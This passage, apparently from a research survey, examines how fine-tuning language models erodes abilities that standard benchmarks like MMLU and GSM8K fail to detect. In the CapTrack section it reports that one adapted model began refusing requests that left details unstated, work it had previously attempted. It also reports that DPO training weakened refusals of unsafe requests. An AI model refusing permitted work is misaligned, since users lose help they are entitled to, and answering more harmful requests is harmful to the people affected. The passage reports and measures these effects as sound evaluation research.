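The usual order has two plausible explanations. Small slips add up over the steps of a GSM8K answer, and a change in how the model writes can lower its score on GSM8K but not on tests scored by probability. The studies mostly vary the number of steps and the scoring method together. The subject scores in *SAE as a Crystal Ball* are some evidence for the first explanation, because engineering and history questions have the same format and engineering lost far more. But answers to engineering questions may be longer and therefore easier to spoil.

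The Galician results point towards the second reason, at least for ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA. IFEval scores fell much further than MMLU scores, although IFEval needs no chain of arithmetic. A better experiment would score the same questions both ways before and after adaptation. The second reason may not be enough on its own, though, because Zhang and colleagues compared letter probabilities and MMLU-Redux scores still fell to chance in their memorisation streams.

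Several other differences prevent a ranking of the methods. Atreya and colleagues set the learning rate at $10^{-4}$, twenty times the higher rate that Lin and colleagues used. This may have caused some of the damage that Atreya and colleagues attribute to plain continual pre-training, although the batch size and training material also differed. Lin and colleagues report GSM8K as part of an average with other tests, so it has no separate row above. *GeRe* followed its models through 15 tasks but used only MMLU from the five tests. A method that preserves MMLU scores in that experiment might still lower GSM8K scores.

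At least one published figure also looks doubtful. In Lin and colleagues' study, LoRA's general score on Gemma is 12.41% at both learning rates, while its MedCalc score differs by 16 points. An identical score from two different runs looks more like a constant failure in the output or a copying error than a measurement of forgetting. It also lowers the LoRA averages across the three models. The two Qwen models kept much more of their general ability under LoRA and learned little about medicine.

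Model size may also matter, but the results are mixed. In *TRACE*, MMLU scores fell much further in the larger Llama 2 and Vicuna models than in the smaller ones. In Yao and colleagues' LoRA experiments, PIQA scores fell by 5.8 points at 70 billion parameters, 1.7 at 13 billion and 5.2 in the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. Lin and colleagues could not test larger models or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, because they no longer had the computing resources.

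## What a stable score does not show

Suppose the company's model has the same five scores after its rounds of training on law, medicine and code as it had before. How much reassurance those scores give depends on the data the model was trained on, before and during those rounds, and on which abilities the five tests leave out.

### Held out from what?

GSM8K and PIQA include thousands of training questions, which some researchers use as tasks in the stream. In *When Less is More*, Zhang, Ruia and colleagues (2025) studied how replay interacts with quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory. They used LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B on eight sets of short language questions, including PIQA, then on GSM8K, then on programming exercises.

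At the usual 16-bit precision, the model averaged 74.4% on the language questions right after learning them. After the GSM8K stage, retention was about 45% without replay and 65% with 0.1% of the language questions replayed. PIQA has about 16,000 training questions, so about 16 of them were replayed. So few questions could hardly reteach everyday physics, and much of the loss was probably a change in how the model answered. These results come from a single run of each set-up.

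In this design, PIQA and GSM8K are both tasks in the training stream. The PIQA score shows whether the model retained a task it had already learned, while the GSM8K score at first shows how well the model learned a new one. These scores aren't comparable with those in *TRACE*, whose stream contains neither test.

The starting model may also have trained on the tests' training questions before the company acquired it. *It's All Training* (2026) compares small models on 22 multiple-choice tests and gives a second average without MMLU, because some of the models had trained on MMLU's training questions. The two averages were almost the same, 26.1% and 26.2% for one of those models. These models scored close to the level of guessing on four-option questions, so training on MMLU's questions had helped them little. A stronger model might gain more from such training and then lose that gain during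 adaptation.

A training stream can also cover the same subject as a test without sharing any of its questions. For this reason, *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* leaves mathematics out of its general tests. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on mathematics and, in separate runs, on logic and on medicine. The general score in the table is the average of MMLU, MMLU-Pro and AGIEval without mathematics.

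| Fine-tuned on | New skill, before | New skill, after | General, before | General, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 18.9% | 21.8% | 45.2% | 37.3% |
| Logic | 45.0% | 73.8% | 45.2% | 36.6% |
| Medicine | 50.2% | 64.8% | 45.2% | 35.6% |

The general score before training is 45.21% in all three cases, so the checks seem to use the same questions each time, with mathematics removed and medicine left in. Those questions suit the first row better than the last. Six of MMLU's medical and biological subjects contain 1,089 of its 14,042 questions. If the model gained 14.5 points on those, as it did on the medical exam questions, its MMLU score would rise by 1.1 points, which would hide a similar loss on the other subjects. The medical check also lacked the mathematics questions, which are among the most likely to show damage. A check that suits every stream would need a different set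 of questions for each, and its averages could then not be compared between streams.

### Memorised answers

GSM8K has been public since 2021, and copies of its questions have spread across the web. If test questions or close copies are in a model's training data, this contamination can raise its score without any gain in skill.

For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI commissioned about a thousand new problems, called GSM1k, and matched them to GSM8K in the number of steps, the size of the answers and how often people solve them. Some models scored up to 13 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K in the first version of the paper, and up to 8 points lower in the revised version. The Phi and Mistral families had a gap at almost every model size. The strongest models from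 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had little or no gap.

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the variants. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B each scored about the same on both. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

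Both studies compare models at a single point in time. In a check for forgetting, memorised answers can distort the result in either direction. Let $s$ be the share of new problems the model can solve, $m$ the share of test problems whose answers the starting model had memorised, and $r$ the share of those answers it still remembers. If it always gets a remembered problem right, its score is

$$S = s + m\,r\,(1-s)$$

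Suppose the starting model solves 60% of new problems and has memorised the answers to 20% of GSM8K. It scores 68%.

| What happens during adaptation | Skill on new problems | GSM8K score | True change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised answers fade, skill stays | 60% | 60% | 0 | −8 |
| Skill falls, memorised answers stay | 40% | 52% | −20 | −16 |
| Both fall | 40% | 40% | −20 | −28 |
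| Skill falls, and the new data contain half the test | 40% | 70% | −20 | +2 |

In the first row, the model appears to have lost skill but has only forgotten memorized test answers. In the second, the score understates the real loss by a fifth, because the model still remembers those answers and $m = 1/5$. The last row is a risk in continual pre-training on recent web pages or program code, which may include copies of public tests.

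Forgetting memorised answers can't fully explain the largest losses. A model that scores 13 points higher on GSM8K than on GSM1k can lose at most about 13 points by forgetting the answers, but the smaller Llama 2 model in *TRACE* lost 22.6. Memorisation matters more when the differences are small, as when a paper reports that its method loses three points and a rival method loses seven. A researcher can test for this by running GSM8K and a set of new variants of its problems before and after adaptation. If only the GSM8K score falls, the model has probably forgotten answers but can still do the arithmetic.

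### Tuning to the check

Researchers who develop a method against forgetting usually try many settings and report the one that worked best. If they choose that setting using the same tests they report, some of the apparent retention is luck. Suppose 20 settings all cause the same true loss, and each measured change has a standard error of one point, as in the earlier GSM8K example. The best of the 20 will look 1.9 points better than it is, on average.

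Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, trained chat models to refuse harmful requests while protecting their other abilities. Their method works out which changes to the weights would most affect the model's error on small sets of general examples. It then removes that part from every safety update $g$:

$$\tilde{g} = g - U U^{\top} g$$

The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the protected directions. For a very small step, the remaining update leaves the error on the general examples unchanged.

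The protected directions go out of date as the weights change, so Sun and colleagues compared ways of refreshing them. On Qwen2.5 7B, the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, was 59.9% with a refresh every two steps, 63.4% with one every five, 61.9% with one every ten and 60.8% with no refresh. Their main table reports the five-step result. These scores have a standard error of about two points on IFEval's 541 prompts, so the five-step version's lead may be partly due to chance.

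The same experiments show that the abilities a model keeps can depend on which examples are protected. The model was trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies with one marked as better. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, dropped from 3.3% to 1.6%. The score stayed at 3.2% when Sun and colleagues protected examples about truthfulness, but fell to 1.9% when they protected only examples of helpful replies. A developer who chose the protected examples with GSM8K and MMLU in mind could keep both scores level and still lose abilities that no example represented.

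One safeguard is to separate the tests that guide development from those in the final report, as Joshi and colleagues did by splitting each benchmark in two. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) did something similar on a much larger scale in *Thomson*, when they adapted Qwen3.5-397B, an open model, to legal, tax and journalistic work at Thomson Reuters.

During development, the team used a small set of tests for retained skills that took little compute. They meant these tests to measure retention without openly optimising for benchmarks. They also used an automatic search to choose the mix of training data for the later stages. After the two rounds of preference training, they checked the model on prompts kept out of both the search and the training. The final report compares the finished model with its starting model and eight others on about two dozen measures, using the same program and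 prompts for all of them.

Chen and colleagues say that their approach almost completely eliminates forgetting. The average over all the measures rose from 73.0% to 78.5%, and the long-document score rose from 53.0% to 75.3%. But coding fell from 43.9% to 39.9%, factual accuracy from 76.2% to 73.7%, and mathematics from 94.9% to 94.0%. Coding lost nearly a tenth of its starting score, and readers can see this only because the final table covers more than the company's target domains.

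The prompts held out from training came from the same kinds of task as the training prompts. A good result on them shows that the model did not merely learn particular prompts, but it does not show how the model performs on kinds of task that neither set included.

### Saturation and the harder tests

The five tests are too easy for the strongest models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached 96.8% on GSM8K in 2024, and OpenAI's o3 scored about 93% on MMLU in 2025. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions are faulty, so stronger models released since then have almost no room to improve on it. In the *Thomson* comparison, eight of the ten large models scored at least 94% in mathematics.

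This state, called saturation, is usually a complaint about comparing new models with one another. It also makes a test less sensitive to forgetting. A common simple model of testing gives the chance of a right answer as

$$S = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}$$

where $a$ is the model's ability and $d$ is the difficulty of the question. If a model scores 60% on questions of equal difficulty and its ability falls by one unit, its score drops to 36%. A model that starts at 97% and loses the same amount still scores 92%. It had ability to spare, and most of what it lost was more than the questions required.

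(In the earlier calculation for GSM8K, a fixed loss of accuracy per step hurt good models most. The two results are compatible, because a model that gets 99.5% of steps right has to lose a lot of ability before it gets only 98.5% right.)

Most studies of forgetting use much smaller models, which the tests still separate well. Sun and colleagues report that the Qwen2.5 chat models score 37.1% on MMLU with 0.5 billion parameters, 65.4% with 3 billion and 73.5% with 7 billion. But small models are more likely to be too weak for the tests. Llama 3.2 1B averaged 27.3% on the general tests in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch* before any fine-tuning, so its score had little room to fall.

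Three newer tests repair some of the faults.

| Test | What it repairs | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (2024) | Up to ten options, harder questions | Some wrong answer keys from its sources |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (2025) | Harder versions of all 23 tasks, fewer shortcuts | Too hard for many small models |
| Global PIQA (2025) | Questions written in 116 language varieties | Only two options |

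MMLU-Pro has more than 12,000 questions in 14 subjects. With ten options per question, guessing gets 10% right on average. If the share of questions a model can answer without guessing falls by 10 points, its score falls by 9 points, compared with 7.5 on MMLU, which has four options. MMLU-Pro's questions also need more reasoning than MMLU's, and models do better on them when they write out their working.

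*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) uses MMLU-Pro as a proxy for general capability. After reinforcement learning on several tasks at once, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 44.3% to 46.9%, while Qwen3 8B fell from 74.3% to 69.7% and GPT-OSS-20B from 73.6% to 68.5%. The paper concludes that none of the three forgot catastrophically, which is fair if "catastrophically" means a collapse. But the two drops of about five points are far too large to be sampling error if the scores come from the full test set.

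Kazemi and colleagues made BIG-Bench Extra Hard by replacing each BIG-Bench Hard task with a harder one that tests similar skills. When they released it, the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%. It would suit checking a strong starting model for forgetting, but a typical 7-billion-parameter model would start so low that even severe forgetting could hardly lower its score.

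For Global PIQA, 335 researchers from 65 countries wrote questions in their own languages, many about local food, customs and objects. Strong models did well overall but scored up to 37 points lower in some languages with little text online. A model adapted to English contracts might lose ability in one of those languages while its score on the original PIQA, which is all in English, stays the same.

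### Facts without options

MMLU questions list the right answer alongside three wrong ones, so a model that can no longer produce a fact by itself may still pick it out. Scores on closed-book recall tests, which supply neither options nor reference text, can therefore fall while MMLU scores hold steady or rise.

Hui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern after ordinary instruction tuning in *HFT*. They trained Llama 2 models that had only been pre-trained on Tülu v2, a broad collection of instructions and responses, and compared their scores on six of the usual general tests with their scores on three tests of recall. The table shows three of the general tests and all three recall tests.

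| Test | 7B, before | 7B, after | 13B, before | 13B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 41.6% | 48.5% | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| GSM8K | 12.0% | 25.0% | 34.5% | 45.0% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39.9% | 42.2% | 50.7% | 47.8% |
| Natural Questions (recall) | 12.9% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 0.7% |
| TriviaQA (recall) | 40.2% | 26.4% | 24.0% | 9.2% |
| HotpotQA (recall) | 15.6% | 14.5% | 13.4% | 4.9% |

The smaller model improved on MMLU, GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard but lost a third of its TriviaQA score, so a check with only those three benchmarks would have missed the loss. The larger model's scores fell slightly on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, but its recall scores fell much further.

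Hui and colleagues propose half fine-tuning as a remedy. In each round of training, they freeze about half of the weight matrices in every part of the network and update the rest, choosing a different half each round. The frozen half keeps the model closer to its earlier state. On the smaller model, this restored only part of the lost recall, giving 32.8% on TriviaQA compared with 26.4% for ordinary training. It also gave better scores than ordinary training on MMLU (50.8%) and GSM8K (30.5%).

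The recall scores probably overstate the loss. Scoring required an exact match with the expected answer, and the prompts included no solved examples to show the format, so a model trained to chat may answer correctly in a full sentence and score zero. Before adaptation, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 16 points lower on TriviaQA than the 7-billion-parameter one, although it is unlikely to know less. Grading the replies by meaning would separate lost facts from changed wording.

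Sun and colleagues found a similar split after supervised safety training. The MMLU score of Qwen2.5 7B fell only from 73.5% to 72.0%, but its SimpleQA score fell by about three quarters, from 3.3% to 0.8%.

### What CapTrack measures

In *CapTrack*, Thede and colleagues defined forgetting more broadly, as any systematic drift that harms what a model can do, what it does by default, or how reliably it follows instructions. Their suite has about 19,300 test items. They adapted seven chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, to legal or medical work. They used instruction fine-tuning on 60,000 examples, DPO on 126,000 preference examples, or both. They tested each model three times.

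After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen 3 Next scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% higher on IFEval, but its score for multilingual performance was 16.4% lower. *CapTrack* gives all its figures as relative changes, so a 16.4% fall from a score of 70 would be 11.5 points.

The following table gives average changes for the model families after instruction fine-tuning on legal data. A dash means the paper's main text gives no figure.

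| What was measured | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills, including GSM8K and MMLU-Pro | −4.3% | −11.3% | – |
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Staying consistent over several turns | −16.6% | −10.2% | – |
| Covering the needed points in an answer | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Attempting requests that lack some information | −17.5% | −54.9% | – |
| Length of replies | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |

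A check of knowledge and skills would have shown only a slight decline in Llama, although it had become much less consistent in conversation and had lost up to 29.4% on the multilingual tests. Gemma's multilingual scores hardly moved, but it began to refuse requests that left something unstated, which it would previously have attempted. Its knowledge score fell substantially, mostly in mathematics and code, so testing it on GSM8K would probably have revealed some of the loss.

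Llama also lost 6.3% on WinoGrande and HellaSwag, two common-sense tests that *CapTrack* uses to measure robustness, or whether ability carries over to unfamiliar material. Both resemble PIQA in form, so a check that included PIQA might have detected some of this loss.

Some rows describe changes that are not damage. A law firm may well prefer shorter replies, and Thede and colleagues accept that some changes are trade-offs that depend on the use. An average that counts a 39% cut in length as forgetting makes instruction fine-tuning look worse than many users would find it. The drop in consistency over several turns is harder to defend as something users might prefer.

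The training method affected the loss more than the subject of the training data did. Under matched conditions, the average loss was 2.7% with DPO and 12.7% with instruction fine-tuning. Replacing legal data with general instruction data gave no consistent benefit. Applying DPO after instruction fine-tuning recovered much of what Llama had lost, reducing its loss in following instructions from 13.5% to 1.7%. A company that checked only MMLU would have little reason to add the DPO stage, because its MMLU scores would not have shown the need for it.

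Language models marked the replies for 14 of the 52 measures, so the results could depend on which model did the marking. Thede and colleagues compared ten such models and found that their estimates of the changes typically differed by about 1.1 points. This difference is small compared with most of the losses in the table.

### What a model does by default

An exam score shows what a model can do on a test. It doesn't show whether the model follows a user's request or refuses a dangerous one, and both behaviors can change independently of the score.

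In *TRACE*, Wang and colleagues measured both separately from the general tests. For instruction-following, they used 475 prompts, including requests for emails and questions from online forums, and GPT-4 compared the adapted model's replies with the starting model's. After ordinary training on the eight tasks, GPT-4 preferred the adapted model's reply in 12% of cases and the starting model's in 58%, and called the rest ties. Replaying earlier data barely helped, changing these figures to 15% and 55%. Adding written reasoning to the training data gave 20% and 50%. MMLU and PIQA scores had hardly moved in the smaller Llama 2 model, so those two tests alone would have missed this loss.

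Wang and colleagues tested safety with 178 prompts that ask for hateful speech. GPT-4 judged most pairs of replies to be ties, and they concluded that training on ordinary tasks leaves safety largely unaffected. The evidence covers only one kind of harm, and a tie could mean that both replies were refusals or that both were harmful.

*CapTrack* gives a clearer case of behavior changing while capability held steady. DPO on the legal mixture left knowledge and skills largely intact but weakened refusals of unsafe requests, by an average of 1.1% in the Qwen models and 7.1% in the Llama models. These are relative drops, and even a small one can mean a large rise in the number of harmful requests answered. If a model refused 90 of 100 harmful requests before training, a 7.1% drop would leave it refusing about 84 and answering 16 instead of 10, an increase of more than half.

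Safety training can also change a model's behavior greatly while leaving its exam scores nearly the same. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B to be safer, its score on StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, rose from 44.8% to 90.5%, and the success rate of an automated attack fell from 82% to 32%. The model's MMLU score changed by 1.5 points. If training can improve behavior this much with little effect on MMLU, there is no reason to expect MMLU to change when behavior gets worse.

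### The case for the five tests

The usual tests are still worth running first, despite these limits. A model whose GSM8K score has dropped from 26% to 3% has clearly been damaged, and a developer can see this without a judge model or detailed statistics. There is little point in measuring such a model's tact over several turns of conversation until that damage is fixed.

The tests also let readers compare a new method with older results, provided that the task streams match. Two teams, one in 2023 and one in 2025, measured the smaller Llama 2 chat model before training it on the *TRACE* tasks, and their scores agreed within a point on MMLU, GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard and PIQA. A newly written private test avoids contamination but has no older results to compare with.

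Cost is a weaker reason to run only these five benchmarks than it first appears. The full versions of MMLU, GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard, AGIEval and PIQA have about 32,000 questions in total, well above the 19,300 items in *CapTrack*. They are cheap to run because a program can mark every answer, and MMLU and PIQA usually don't require the model to write a reply. Some *CapTrack* items use prompts of 32,000 tokens, and some need a judge model. But most of its measures need no judge, and a developer could add a few hundred items on refusals, other languages and closed-book recall to the usual five for a small fraction of the cost of training.

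The Qwen 3 Next result is the strongest evidence against this defence. The model's MMLU-Pro and IFEval scores both rose slightly, so a developer who ran the wider tests only after the usual scores fell would not have run them, and users who write in other languages would have been the first to notice the loss.
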